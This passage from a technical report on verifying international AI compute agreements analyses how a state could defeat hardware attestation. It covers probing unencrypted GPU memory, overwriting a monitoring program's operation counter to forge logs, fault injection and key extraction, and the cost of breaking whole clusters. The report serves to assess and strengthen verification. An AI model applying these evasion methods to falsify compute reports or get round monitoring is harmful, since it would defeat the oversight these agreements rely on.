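The other proposed fixes try to establish who has the machine and leave the encryption unchanged. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Sakurai designed a system in which an organisation signs the identity numbers of its own processors, and each check takes a few milliseconds. Like Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which he reports Intel now ships with its attestation software, the system assumes that the verifier can trust the owner.

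### From university budgets to state budgets

The equipment prices leave out the largest expense, the researchers' time. None of the teams has said how much it spent on salaries, but an upper estimate is possible for TEE.fail, whose poster has six authors. If all six had worked on it full-time for two years at $200,000 each per year, the total would have been $2.4 million. That is probably far more than the team spent, and it is about a quarter of the budget that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation, the lower of its two levels for states.

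A state starting now would spend less because the papers are published, and DDRop's design and code are also public. It could also hide the work on a given machine without much trouble. DDRop takes minutes to install, and KU Leuven says that an attack like Battering RAM leaves no trace. The university lists government surveillance as one way someone might get the necessary access.

University teams have attacked memory outside the chip package at least four times in about a year, on both memory generations in common use. They paid for these attacks themselves, so a state can afford them too.

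## Memory inside the GPU package

Every interposer attack on CPU memory relied on a socket. Server memory comes on modules that plug into the motherboard, so the researchers could fit a circuit board between the two. An AI GPU's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has no socket and sits in the same sealed package as the processor. On the H100, NVIDIA relied on the package to protect this memory and did not encrypt it.

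### How HBM sits beside the processor

An HBM *stack* is a pile of memory chips on top of a *base die*, a chip that contains control circuits. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry data between the chips. A stack has eight or 12 memory layers, according to SemiAnalysis. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a 12-layer stack, made by Micron, from a Blackwell server. It holds 36 gigabytes, and each GPU has eight such stacks.

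The stacks sit next to the processor on a slab of silicon that contains the wiring between them. Packaging engineers also call this slab an interposer, but it is part of the product, unlike the attack devices of the same name. A module of ordinary server memory has 64 data lines, plus a few for error correction. A stack of HBM4, the version in Rubin, has more than two thousand signal lines, which Counterpoint Research divides into 32 channels of 64 bits. The lines run underneath the chips, so nobody can touch them without opening the package.

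The H100's confidential mode guards a region of this memory with firewalls on the chip. Data inside the region is *plaintext*, meaning it is unencrypted. The firewalls stop requests that arrive through the GPU's normal connections, but they can't stop a probe that touches the memory wires.

### Why NVIDIA left it unencrypted

The H100's confidential mode does not encrypt the GPU's HBM. When NVIDIA's engineers introduced the mode in 2023, they wrote that they considered this memory "secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers". Leaving it unencrypted also let the GPU use it at full speed.

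The word "common" is important because data travels between the HBM and the processor over wires, as it does in a server's ordinary memory. The engineers judged that the attackers they had in mind wouldn't have the tools to reach those wires. That judgement, based on equipment and budgets, is probably right for a dishonest technician in a cloud data centre, but it doesn't cover a state with a chip-packaging laboratory and spare GPUs.

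Academic researchers have also mostly assumed that memory inside the GPU package is safe. Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS*, trace this assumption to Graviton, a 2018 GPU TEE design that treated on-package memory as extremely hard to snoop on or tamper with. Many later designs adopted it, including Yang and Jog's own, which stores security-critical data in HBM. They also report that NVIDIA regards attacks on HBM as hypothetical. The number of papers that trust HBM is weak evidence that it is safe, because they share an assumption and don't report testing it.

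The H100 keeps code and data unencrypted in its memory while processing them. Gu and colleagues write that they "must ultimately be in plaintext" there for the GPU to process them, but a GPU could instead decrypt data as it enters the processor, as AMD and Intel CPUs do.

NVIDIA already encrypts memory traffic on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit on the circuit board, outside the processor's package. In release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) states that "transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted". GPUs with memory inside the package handle the same kind of data, so its sensitivity doesn't explain why NVIDIA encrypts only the wires that common tools can reach.

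### What encryption would cost

HBM moves far more data than any other connection on a GPU. The table compares it with NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, on Blackwell and Rubin. The figures come from VentureBeat and are in terabytes per second per GPU.

| Generation | HBM | NVLink | HBM traffic relative to NVLink | NVLink encrypted in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 3.35 | 0.9 | 3.7 times | No |
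| Blackwell | about 8 | 1.8 | 4.4 times | Yes |
| Rubin | about 22 | 3.6 | 6.1 times | Yes |

The CPU limits the speed of encrypted transfers over PCIe, its connection to the GPU, because it does the encryption in software. On the H100, these transfers ran at about 4 gigabytes a second, and at that rate one second of HBM traffic would take 14 minutes to encrypt. Yang and Jog measured only 1.3 gigabytes a second when the GPU fetched data from CPU memory on demand. Neither figure shows how fast dedicated circuits could encrypt HBM traffic.

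NVLink is a better guide. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, NVIDIA removed encryption from the link "to improve performance". For Blackwell, the next generation, it built encryption circuits into the link, which carries 1.8 terabytes a second. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the circuits run at or near the link's full speed. A customer later confirmed that encrypted NVLink worked on a server with eight GPUs.

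Encrypting HBM would take several times as many circuits as encrypting NVLink. Suppose one AES engine encrypts a 16-byte block on every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, or 32 gigabytes a second. Blackwell would then need about 56 engines for NVLink and 250 for HBM, and Rubin would need about 113 and 690. The engines would use power and take up space on the processor, which is the most expensive piece of silicon in the machine. NVIDIA plans to move other memory circuits off the processor to free that space for computing.

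*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) calls the overhead of encrypting every HBM access "prohibitive" but doesn't measure it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured language models running in Intel's CPU TEEs, which encrypt memory, and found that they usually lost less than 10 per cent of their speed on a single processor. A CPU moves much less data than a GPU, so this doesn't prove that HBM encryption would have a low overhead. Still, "prohibitive" looks too strong, given that NVIDIA already encrypts NVLink in hardware. HBM encryption seems possible, but commercial customers have little reason to pay for it.

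A verifier would also need to know what kind of encryption the memory used. Deterministic encryption needs no extra storage, but it would leave HBM with the same weaknesses as CPU memory. Full protection needs room for counters and integrity tags. Yang and Jog note that Intel's older SGX set aside a quarter of its protected memory for these. On a Rubin GPU, which has up to 288 gigabytes according to Jon Peddie Research, a quarter would be 72 gigabytes. As with CPU memory, protecting only a small region would avoid most of that loss.

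### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced HBM encryption. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that both Hopper and Blackwell restrict access to HBM but keep its contents in plaintext.

Neither team tested a Blackwell GPU. Chrapek and colleagues gave no source for their claim. They couldn't check it because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode, so they ran their GPU tests on an H100. Jain and colleagues used the L40S, an older card with ordinary graphics memory.

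NVIDIA's own documents support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which NVIDIA updated for Blackwell in August 2025, describes two new kinds of encryption, one on NVLink and one in hardware on PCIe. NVIDIA's overview of the Blackwell architecture advertises the same two. The August 2025 release notes are stronger evidence. They describe the B200, which is a Blackwell GPU with HBM, in almost the same words as the RTX PRO 6000, but only the RTX PRO 6000's entry includes the sentence about encrypted memory.

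Performance figures also suggest that HBM is not encrypted. When NVIDIA tested a large language model on B300 GPUs in 2026, confidential mode reduced its throughput by 1 to 7.5 per cent. NVIDIA attributed the slowdown on Blackwell to the time needed to submit work securely and to slower transfers from the CPU. Encrypting HBM would probably have added a third cause. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, also lists CPU memory, PCIe and NVLink among the things confidential computing encrypts, but not HBM.

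The white paper mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". This is probably loose wording for encrypted transfers rather than a claim that the GPU's memory is encrypted, because the white paper also covers Hopper, and NVIDIA's engineers have said outright that Hopper's HBM is unencrypted.

The evidence that Blackwell's HBM is plaintext rests on what NVIDIA leaves out of its lists, so it isn't quite conclusive, but it is much stronger than an unsourced sentence in a paper about performance. A verifier should assume that the HBM is plaintext unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

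### Rubin and the move into the stack

The evidence on Rubin is weaker. NVIDIA says on its product page that the Vera Rubin rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". The H100 protects its memory by restricting access, so protection doesn't imply encryption. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, but this would establish memory encryption only if "every bus" included the wires inside the GPU package.

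Until NVIDIA explicitly says that Rubin encrypts its HBM, it is safer to assume that this memory is plaintext too. The 72 GPUs in a rack can together move almost 1,600 terabytes a second to and from HBM, while NVIDIA's datasheet gives 260 terabytes a second for all NVLink traffic. Encrypting the larger flow would be a remarkable achievement, and NVIDIA would probably advertise it.

A bigger change will come after Rubin. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a custom form of HBM that moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die of the stack. NVIDIA will also use the underlying technology in its own future GPUs, and Heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* names Feynman as the first to use custom HBM. NVIDIA promises up to 30 per cent more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, the next version of HBM, and up to 25 per cent more room for computing circuits.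 These figures are projections, since HBM4E isn't due until 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

The move would make probing harder in one way. Standard HBM follows a public specification, so an attacker knows what each line carries. Counterpoint Research points out that NVIDIA could replace the standard connection between the two chips with a private one, which an attacker would first have to decode. But NVIDIA describes the new connection as narrower, which might make probing easier because there would be fewer lines to tap.

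If NVIDIA later added encryption in the memory controller, as CPU makers do, NVHBM's memory layers would hold ciphertext, but data would still travel from the processor to the base die in plaintext. To protect data on that path, NVIDIA would have to put encryption circuits on the processor, which would use some of the space it had gained.

### What reading the memory would give a cheater

Reading HBM helps a prover only when the memory contains someone else's secrets. The questions in the verifier's safety tests are one example, because they have to pass through HBM for the model to answer them. A foreign company that rented GPUs in the prover's country would also expose its model weights and its customers' data to the prover.

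Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a raw copy of a GPU's memory in about eight hours. They relied on the regular layout of the weights, which software that runs language models usually stores in long unbroken stretches. They obtained the copy through a modified driver, on a GPU without confidential mode, so their experiment covers only what an attacker can do after gaining access to the memory.

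The researchers' program CloakLM scatters the weights around the memory, and with it running they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. They don't claim it works against an attacker who can read the tables that record where everything is. GPUs commonly keep those tables in their own memory, so a state that could read all of the HBM might get them too. Scattering the weights also wouldn't hide a test question, which is only a short piece of text.

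The most valuable secret in HBM could be the monitoring program's signing key, especially if every GPU used the same one. The verifier can avoid this by giving each chip a different key and keeping it out of HBM.

NVIDIA stores the GPU's identity key in the processor's fuses rather than in HBM, and Gu and colleagues found that only one security engine on the chip can read it. Someone who could read and write all of HBM would therefore still not have the key and couldn't imitate the GPU in software. This is an advantage over Intel's servers, whose attestation key TEE.fail captured.

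### What altering it would give

A prover that could write to HBM wouldn't need the identity key, because it could let the GPU produce an accurate report and then change what the GPU did next.

Suppose a monitoring program on each GPU counts arithmetic operations and keeps the total in HBM. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If an attacker overwrote the total with 10^20, the program would sign a log showing a tenth of the real amount. The attacker could write any value to unencrypted HBM, whereas DDRop, the 2026 attack on CPU memory, can only make the processor read an old value. Error-correcting codes wouldn't stop this, because they involve no secret and the attacker could calculate the right code for the false total.

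The attacker could also change the program. A GPU fetches its instructions from HBM, so altering them there could make it skip the counting or do a different calculation, and the attestation report would still look correct.

An attestation report can reveal some changes to HBM. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that switch off a faulty memory channel. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that this repair changes the measurements and can make a healthy GPU fail attestation with older drivers. A probe on a working channel burns no fuse, so this check wouldn't detect it.

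Altering data in HBM is harder than reading it, because the attacker has to force a false signal onto a line, at the right address and the right moment, instead of just listening to it. The processor also keeps recently used data in caches on the chip. If the running total is in a cache, the GPU won't read a false value in HBM and may later overwrite it. The prover would also have to modify every GPU whose log it wanted to falsify.

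NVIDIA could also protect the counter, and the code that updates it, by putting them in memory on the processor itself, where the caches are, so that changes to HBM couldn't reach them. A monitor needs very little space, so this would cost much less than encrypting all of HBM. The verifier would still have to make sure that altered instructions couldn't disguise training as some other kind of work.

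*RowHammer* is a way to alter memory without opening the package. Software reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A prover could attempt this because its own training program runs on the GPU that the verifier wants to monitor. Yang and Jog report that GPUHammer, a 2025 attack, flipped bits in ordinary graphics memory, but they know of no successful attack on the HBM of a server GPU. According to Tom's Hardware, HBM4 also supports a refresh method that reduces the risk. RowHammer flips bits only in cells that happen to be weak, so it is poorly suited to replacing one stored number with another.

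With today's servers, a prover has little reason to attack HBM, because it can forge CPU reports far more cheaply with an interposer. HBM becomes an attractive target once CPU makers fix their memory encryption, or if the verifier moves the monitoring program onto the GPU to avoid the CPU's weaknesses.

### Whether anyone has done it

Nobody appears to have published a successful probe of the HBM in a working AI accelerator. The closest public work is TechInsights' analysis of the B300's memory, which shows that a commercial laboratory can take a stack apart and examine its structure and materials. To cheat, a prover would also have to keep the GPU running after opening the package.

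There is no published price or measured failure rate for the attempt. Gu and colleagues expect it to ruin most chips but don't quantify the risk.

Chrapek and colleagues put the price of their H100 at about $30,000, so destroying 100 such GPUs in failed attempts would cost roughly $3 million. Most university groups could not afford that. It is 30 per cent of the budget that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation and 0.3 per cent of the budget for an OC5 operation. Equipment and staff would add to the cost, though a state with an advanced packaging industry already has much of both.

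Even if probing HBM is feasible, its cost is one reason to expect few academic attempts. University researchers also have easier targets in CPU memory, and a state laboratory that succeeded would keep quiet. The lack of publications is evidence that a cheap academic project can't probe HBM, but it doesn't show whether a state could.

If a prover's own industry supplied the HBM for its accelerators, the government might not need to probe anything. It could order a base die with an extra circuit that copied or changed data. All data going in and out of a stack passes through this die, which has traditionally come from the company that makes the memory. Encryption on the processor would hide the data from such a circuit, and integrity checks with counters would expose any changes. Without these protections, a verifier has to trust the memory supplier as well as the company that made the processor.

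## Keys inside the silicon, and the cost of breaking a whole cluster

Even a prover with full control of a GPU's memory can't sign reports as that GPU without extracting the attestation key from the processor itself.

Laboratories have extracted secrets from other processors, and some have published figures for what it took per chip. An AI cluster has thousands of chips, so the prover's total cost depends mainly on whether it has to repeat the work on every one.

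### What a laboratory can do to a chip

Chip companies run *failure-analysis* laboratories to find out why faulty chips don't work. Much of the same equipment can extract secrets from healthy ones.

| Type of attack | How it works | What it can achieve | Opens the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Disturbs the chip for an instant through its power supply, a magnetic pulse or a laser | Makes the chip skip a check, such as the one that admits only signed firmware | Only with a laser |
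| Side-channel analysis | Measures power use, radiation or timing | Infers a key while the chip is using it | Usually not |
| Optical probing | Observes working transistors through the back of the chip | Locates a circuit or reads the values in it | Yes |
| Electron- and ion-beam imaging | Scans the bare silicon for differences in electric charge | Reads stored bits, including some kinds of fuse | Yes |
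| Microprobing | Touches a fine needle to an internal wire | Records data moving between parts of the chip | Yes |
| Circuit editing | Cuts and adds wires with an ion beam | Disables a protection or fixes a signal at one value | Yes |

An extracted key is more useful to a cheating state than an edited circuit. A key is a number, so software can copy it and sign with it anywhere. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that stop working without a licence, lists circuit editing as a threat because an ion beam could wire a security circuit permanently into its "valid" state. But an attacker would have to repeat that edit on each chip.

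Estimates of the equipment cost differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) cites a survey in which about $1,000 of equipment was enough to repeat many fault attacks. For smart-card chips, *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) gives €75,000 to €370,000, depending on how deep the attacker has to go, and millions for a full laboratory. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives $500,000 to $2 million for an ion beam, an electron microscope and the computers to process the images, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent such a facility. That estimate is for a proposed AI inference chip but is based on the cost of reverse-engineering cryptographic chips. None of the estimates is for extracting a key from a GPU like the H100.

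### The Infineon security chip

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, announced that he had broken a *trusted platform module* (TPM) made by the German company Infineon. A TPM is a security chip that stores a computer's keys. He opened the package, got past a protective mesh and put a needle on the connection between the chip's processor and its memory, where the data was unencrypted.

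The work took him six months according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, and about nine according to Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* reported that his microscope retailed for about $70,000. He also used up numerous chips. He then needed only six more hours to get a licence key from an Xbox 360, which contained a related Infineon chip. The six-hour figure comes from a weak source, *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010), a news report copied onto a blog, but it is plausible that the second attack went much faster.

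An Infineon executive told CBS News that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". Tarnovsky replied, in effect, that his technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same design. Both were right, because an attacker had to open each chip separately but didn't have to spend another six months working out how. Infineon's point is reassuring for the owner of one laptop, but a state with 10,000 identical chips would care more that the technique can be reused.

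Tarnovsky's method would be hard to repeat on a GPU. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) described features below 220 nanometres and four or more layers of wiring as small. An H100 has 80 billion transistors that are much smaller, and a needle that could touch a single wire on a 2010 chip would cover many wires on an H100.

### AMD's security processor

Fault attacks don't require the attacker to reach individual wires. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and their colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the security processor that signs attestation reports in AMD's server CPUs. They briefly lowered its supply voltage at start-up, which made it accept firmware they had signed themselves. Their equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 programming device.

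The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processor that supported confidential virtual machines at the time, Zen 1 to Zen 3. Only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but the microcontroller made about 1,100 attempts an hour automatically. The average wait for a success was between 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took the team less than four hours.

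TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's attestation key, but the Berlin team did on these older processors. They also defeated a protection that AMD had added in case a key leaked. AMD gives each piece of security-relevant firmware a version number from 0 to 255, and the attestation key changes with the version. The chip starts with a secret for version 255 and hashes it once for every step down. Since nobody can reverse a hash, firmware at version 20 can compute the secrets for versions 19 and below but not for 21. A firmware update should therefore make an old stolen key useless. But the team extracted the secrets at the top of the chain, and could then compute valid keys for every version, including versions AMD had not yet written.

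Two years later, *faulTPM* (2023) used the same weakness to extract another secret unique to each chip and break Microsoft's disk encryption in a common configuration.

This case carries over best to an AI cluster because the targets were server processors, the attack left the chip working, and smaller transistors alone don't prevent it. AMD's newer processors and NVIDIA's GPUs may not fail in the same way, because a maker can build in circuits that detect a sudden drop in voltage. NVIDIA has patented one in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. Buhren and Krachenfels thought it was promising but warned that it might miss some disturbances, and the patent doesn't establish which products contain the circuit.

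### A chip whose maker invited attacks

The RP2350, a small processor from the British company Raspberry Pi, has detectors for voltage disturbances. In 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret out of the chip. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entries then succeeded and that the company paid $20,000 for each.

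One winner, Marius Muench, called his entry "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Another, Kévin Courdesses, avoided the voltage detectors by using a laser system he had built himself. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), home-made systems like his have brought the cost below €1,000. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimate of how expensive and complex laser attacks are.

The security company IOActive used an ion beam to image the *antifuses*, the one-time-programmable memory that stores the chip's keys. The image showed only the combined value of two neighbouring bits, so Raspberry Pi wrote that the company had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction. IOActive believed the method would work on antifuse memory in general but had not yet tried it on other designs or finer manufacturing processes. A later academic paper, *Security through Transparency*, describes five fault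 attacks on the chip as well as the imaging work.

Raspberry Pi then strengthened the start-up code in a new version of the chip. In November 2026, Plin reported in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* having broken that version too, while its voltage detectors were set to maximum sensitivity. Plin, an intern at the cryptocurrency-security company Ledger, used a setup that cost about $250,000 and had to cut into the package to expose the back of the chip.

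The hard part was finding where to aim the laser. The chip's permanent setting that disables debugging is stored in several redundant copies, but an ordinary register can override it. Plin didn't know where that register was on the silicon, so he photographed the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. Five comparisons of about 11 hours each gave him three candidate regions, so the laser search for the override covered only about 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area. He found two spots, 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre apart, where a pulse would turn debugging back on, and he read a 128-bit secret through the debugging port.

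The $250,000 figure is the price of the equipment Plin used, and he didn't look for the cheapest that would work, so comparing it with €1,000 doesn't show that the new version raised the cost 250-fold. He also mapped and attacked the same chip, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the map someone could reuse on a second one.

Raspberry Pi ran a second challenge from July 2025 to October 2026, against an encryption routine designed to resist side-channel analysis. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports that the organisers confirmed in September 2026 that they had received no winning entry. The paper is by participants who thought the winning conditions were unclear and published their own results. Surviving a year of attempts by volunteers is a good sign for the routine, but a state could put far more people on the problem for longer.

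### From these chips to an AI accelerator

None of these teams attacked an AI accelerator, which is harder to work on in some ways. Its circuits are finer, and Gu and colleagues warned that opening the package could destroy the accelerator.

In other ways it may be easier. The Infineon chip's makers expected thieves to have it in their hands, so they put a mesh over its circuits and added software traps, which Tarnovsky compared to a time bomb. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such thieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification features on the AI chips themselves will probably have irreparable flaws unless the industry makes a major effort. One reason it gives is that NVIDIA's chips have a broader-purpose control processor instead of a hardware security module. It doesn't mention the separate engine that Gu and colleagues found guarding the H100's identity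 key. But that engine, which keeps out other parts of the GPU, may not resist a laser or an ion beam.

Fault injection is the method most likely to work on an accelerator, because the attacker needs one well-timed error and doesn't have to map the chip. Imaging the fuses is less certain and depends on the fuse type. Circuit editing looks hardest to adapt to accelerators and to repeat across many chips.

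### What a state adds

Academic teams usually stop after an attack succeeds once, while a state can keep refining it until it works nearly every time. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a prover can secretly test attacks on copies of the whole verification system and use only the reliable ones. He adds that the real attack must still get past every layer of defence at once, each time. But if the only layer is the chip's own TEE, rehearsing on a spare server is almost the same as carrying out the real attack.

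A state also has more time than the Infineon and RP2350 projects, which took months. State operations at RAND's top level last several years. A state could start work on a chip when it goes on sale, long before any agreement covers it.

States can also obtain the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) divides attackers into three tiers. The top tier is states with failure-analysis laboratories, which the paper describes as capable of circuit editing, systematic probing and full reverse engineering. The paper argues that these methods don't scale, because probing or editing thousands of chips one by one would be "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". It rates supply-chain interference as a more serious threat.

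### Suppliers and signing keys

A state that can influence the people who design or make a chip may not need a laboratory. It could at least get information from them. Plin spent days finding a register that an engineer with the design files could have located immediately. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* notes that any employee might break a confidentiality agreement and reveal such details. A leak like this would lower the cost of developing an attack, though someone would still have to apply it to each chip.

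A hidden change to the design or manufacture would do more, because every chip in the production run would contain it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that an untrusted manufacturer can compromise the root of trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a handful of firms, with NVIDIA designing the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC making them. This concentration makes the chain easier to guard, but it also means that a single successful infiltration would reach most of the world's accelerators.

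Secret keys held outside the chips offer three further routes:

- **Device keys copied at the factory.** If the equipment that programs the fuses handles the secret half of each chip's key pair, someone could keep a copy. One stolen database would then cover every chip on the list. A chip that generates its own key internally avoids this.
- **The maker's certificate key.** The maker uses this key to certify that a device key belongs to a genuine chip. A thief could invent keys for any number of imaginary chips and certify them all.
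- **The firmware-signing key.** With this the prover could run its own firmware on real chips. The chip should still record that firmware's fingerprint, so the thief would also have to falsify the reference values or find a way round the measurement.

These routes favour whichever state has power over the manufacturer, because a rival state has to recruit an employee or break in. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

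### What it costs to break N devices

If the prover wants to break N devices, the total cost is

C(N) = F + N·c

F is the *fixed cost* of developing the attack, including staff, a laboratory and practice chips. The *per-device cost*, c, is the cost of applying the finished attack to one more device.

Failures have to go into c. Suppose each attempt costs k in labour and machine time, a working device is worth v, and a fraction q of attempts destroy the device. For each success the prover needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average and destroys q/(1 − q) devices along the way, so

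c = (k + qv)/(1 − q)

In an invented example, F is $200 million, k is $20,000, v is $40,000 and q is 0.5. Each success takes two attempts on average, which cost $40,000, and ruins one chip worth $40,000, so c is $80,000. Breaking 10,000 GPUs costs $800 million plus the $200 million fixed cost, or $1 billion.

Suppose the attack targets servers instead, at $1,000 per eight-GPU server. The prover has to attack 1,250 servers, which costs $1.25 million. With the same fixed cost, the total is only about $201 million.

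This table varies the fraction destroyed and the size of the cluster, and leaves the other figures unchanged.

| Attack | Cost per GPU (c) | Total for 10,000 GPUs | Total for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each GPU, 10% destroyed | about $26,700 | $467 million | $2.9 billion |
| On each GPU, 50% destroyed | $80,000 | $1 billion | $8.2 billion |
| On each GPU, 90% destroyed | $560,000 | $5.8 billion | $56.2 billion |
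| On each eight-GPU server | $125 | $201 million | $213 million |

The smaller cluster would be much less useful to a cheater. If it used H100s, it would need about 290 days to reach a cap of 10^26 operations, ten times as long as the larger one.

The total cost depends heavily on the fraction of chips destroyed, and practice lowers that fraction. Ruining 1,000 practice chips at $60,000 each, including the chip and the attempt, would cost a state $60 million. If that practice cut the failure rate from 50 to 10 per cent, the state would save about $533 million on a cluster of 10,000 chips. A published failure rate from a university's first few attempts would therefore be a poor guide to what a state would achieve.

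Machine time could be a tighter limit than money. At a failure rate of 50 per cent, the prover needs 20,000 attempts. If each attempt occupied an ion-beam machine for a day, the job would take 55 machines a year. At $500,000 to $2 million per set of equipment, the machines would cost $28 million to $110 million, which fits within the invented fixed cost. Finding enough skilled operators who could keep a secret might be harder than buying the machines.

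*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives no calculation for its claim that such a campaign is implausible. On the invented figures, a campaign against 10,000 GPUs would use the entire budget that RAND assigns to a top-priority state operation. That would be a serious obstacle, but not an insurmountable one. Nobody has published values of k and q for an AI accelerator.

The server attack is much less speculative. Interposers on the memory bus already work that way, and their fixed cost was far below $200 million. If TEE.fail cost $2.4 million, the earlier upper estimate, attacking 1,250 servers would cost less than $4 million in total. A fault attack like the one on AMD's processors would also be cheap. If each server took five hours, 1,250 would take 6,250 hours, or roughly three years' work for one person.

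### When one break serves many machines

The formula assumes that the prover has to break every device separately. If all the chips contain the same secret, breaking one is enough, and the cost in the first example falls to F + c, or $200.08 million, however large the cluster. Secret Network made the mistake of sharing its master key in this way.

Giving each chip its own key is necessary but not sufficient. Each AMD processor has its own key, but Buhren and Krachenfels could take the key from any one of them and sign false reports about a server they had never touched. In their scenario, the customer checked only that a genuine AMD processor had signed the report, not which one.

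A verifier of a compute agreement can do better, because it can demand regular reports from every declared chip. If each of 10,000 chips must report using its own key, someone who steals one key can fake reports for only one chip, provided that the monitoring programs don't share a signing key.

Separate GPU keys don't help if the monitoring program runs on the CPU, because the prover can then attack one CPU per server, as in the cheap case above.

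### What registries change

The verifier needs a list of all the chips to demand a report from each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity and tracks it from manufacture to destruction. The authors consider this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

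For attestation, the registry should record each chip's public key as well as its serial number. A thief with the maker's certificate key then couldn't invent chips, because the fake chips' keys wouldn't be in the registry. The thief also couldn't issue a new key for a real chip, because it wouldn't match the recorded one. But if the thief had copied the original device keys at the factory, the forgeries would match the registry.

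A registry also makes destroyed chips harder to explain. In the example with a 50 per cent failure rate, the prover ruins 10,000 GPUs to break another 10,000. If all of them are registered, the verifier will see half of a 20,000-GPU cluster disappear. The prover then loses much more than $40,000 a chip, because each missing chip adds to the evidence against it.

The same applies if the prover can extract a key only by destroying the chip. It can keep sending reports as the destroyed chip, but it needs another GPU to do the forbidden training. If the registry were complete, the prover would have no undeclared GPU to use. Inspectors could also open racks at random to check that the chip named in the reports still exists.

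A registry does much less against a fault attack that leaves the chip working. The prover could also evade the registry by practicing on older chips it bought before the registry began or, if it makes its own accelerators, on chips it never registers.

### What revocation changes

Revocation limits how widely a prover can use one stolen key. If the same key appears in two places at once, or signs for more work than one chip could do, the verifier can ask the maker to revoke it. The prover then has to pay c for another key. To avoid this, the prover will use each key for only one chip, so the cost is again multiplied by N.

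Whether revocation works depends on the design. AMD's first attestation keys were static, and nobody could revoke them. The versioned keys that followed let a verifier reject old firmware, but the 2021 attack recovered the secrets behind every version. The flaw was in start-up code built permanently into the chip, so new firmware couldn't remove it.

Revoking individual keys also requires the verifier to know which ones the prover has stolen. If a defector reveals that the prover can reliably extract keys from one generation of GPU, but not which chips it has attacked, the verifier's only safe response is to stop trusting the whole generation, including the chips in its own country if the agreement applies to both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is 120 times the cost of the attack in the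 first example, so the verifier might well leave the old keys in service.

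## What a state could gain by cheating

A billion-dollar attack makes sense only if the breach it hides is worth more than that to the state, which depends on the rule being broken. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance. A state that broke this rule would gain only secrecy, since it could have done the training openly. A state that broke a cap would get a model that the other side has agreed not to build, and one that broke a pause would make progress while its rival made none.

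### The parts that have a price

Computing is the easiest part to price. Verification researchers usually measure it in H100-equivalents, although newer chips have overtaken the H100. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, not including networking and buildings. If the chips last four years, the 29-day run to 10^26 operations uses up about $60 million of their value. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the power draw of such a cluster as 150 megawatts (MW). At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the run would cost about $8 million.

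So one forbidden run costs roughly $70 million on a $3 billion cluster, plus staff and failed experiments. The $70 million is part of the cost of cheating because a training cap still lets the state use its chips for other work, and a secret run takes them away from that work for a month. Neither the $70 million nor the $3 billion measures what the state would gain by cheating.

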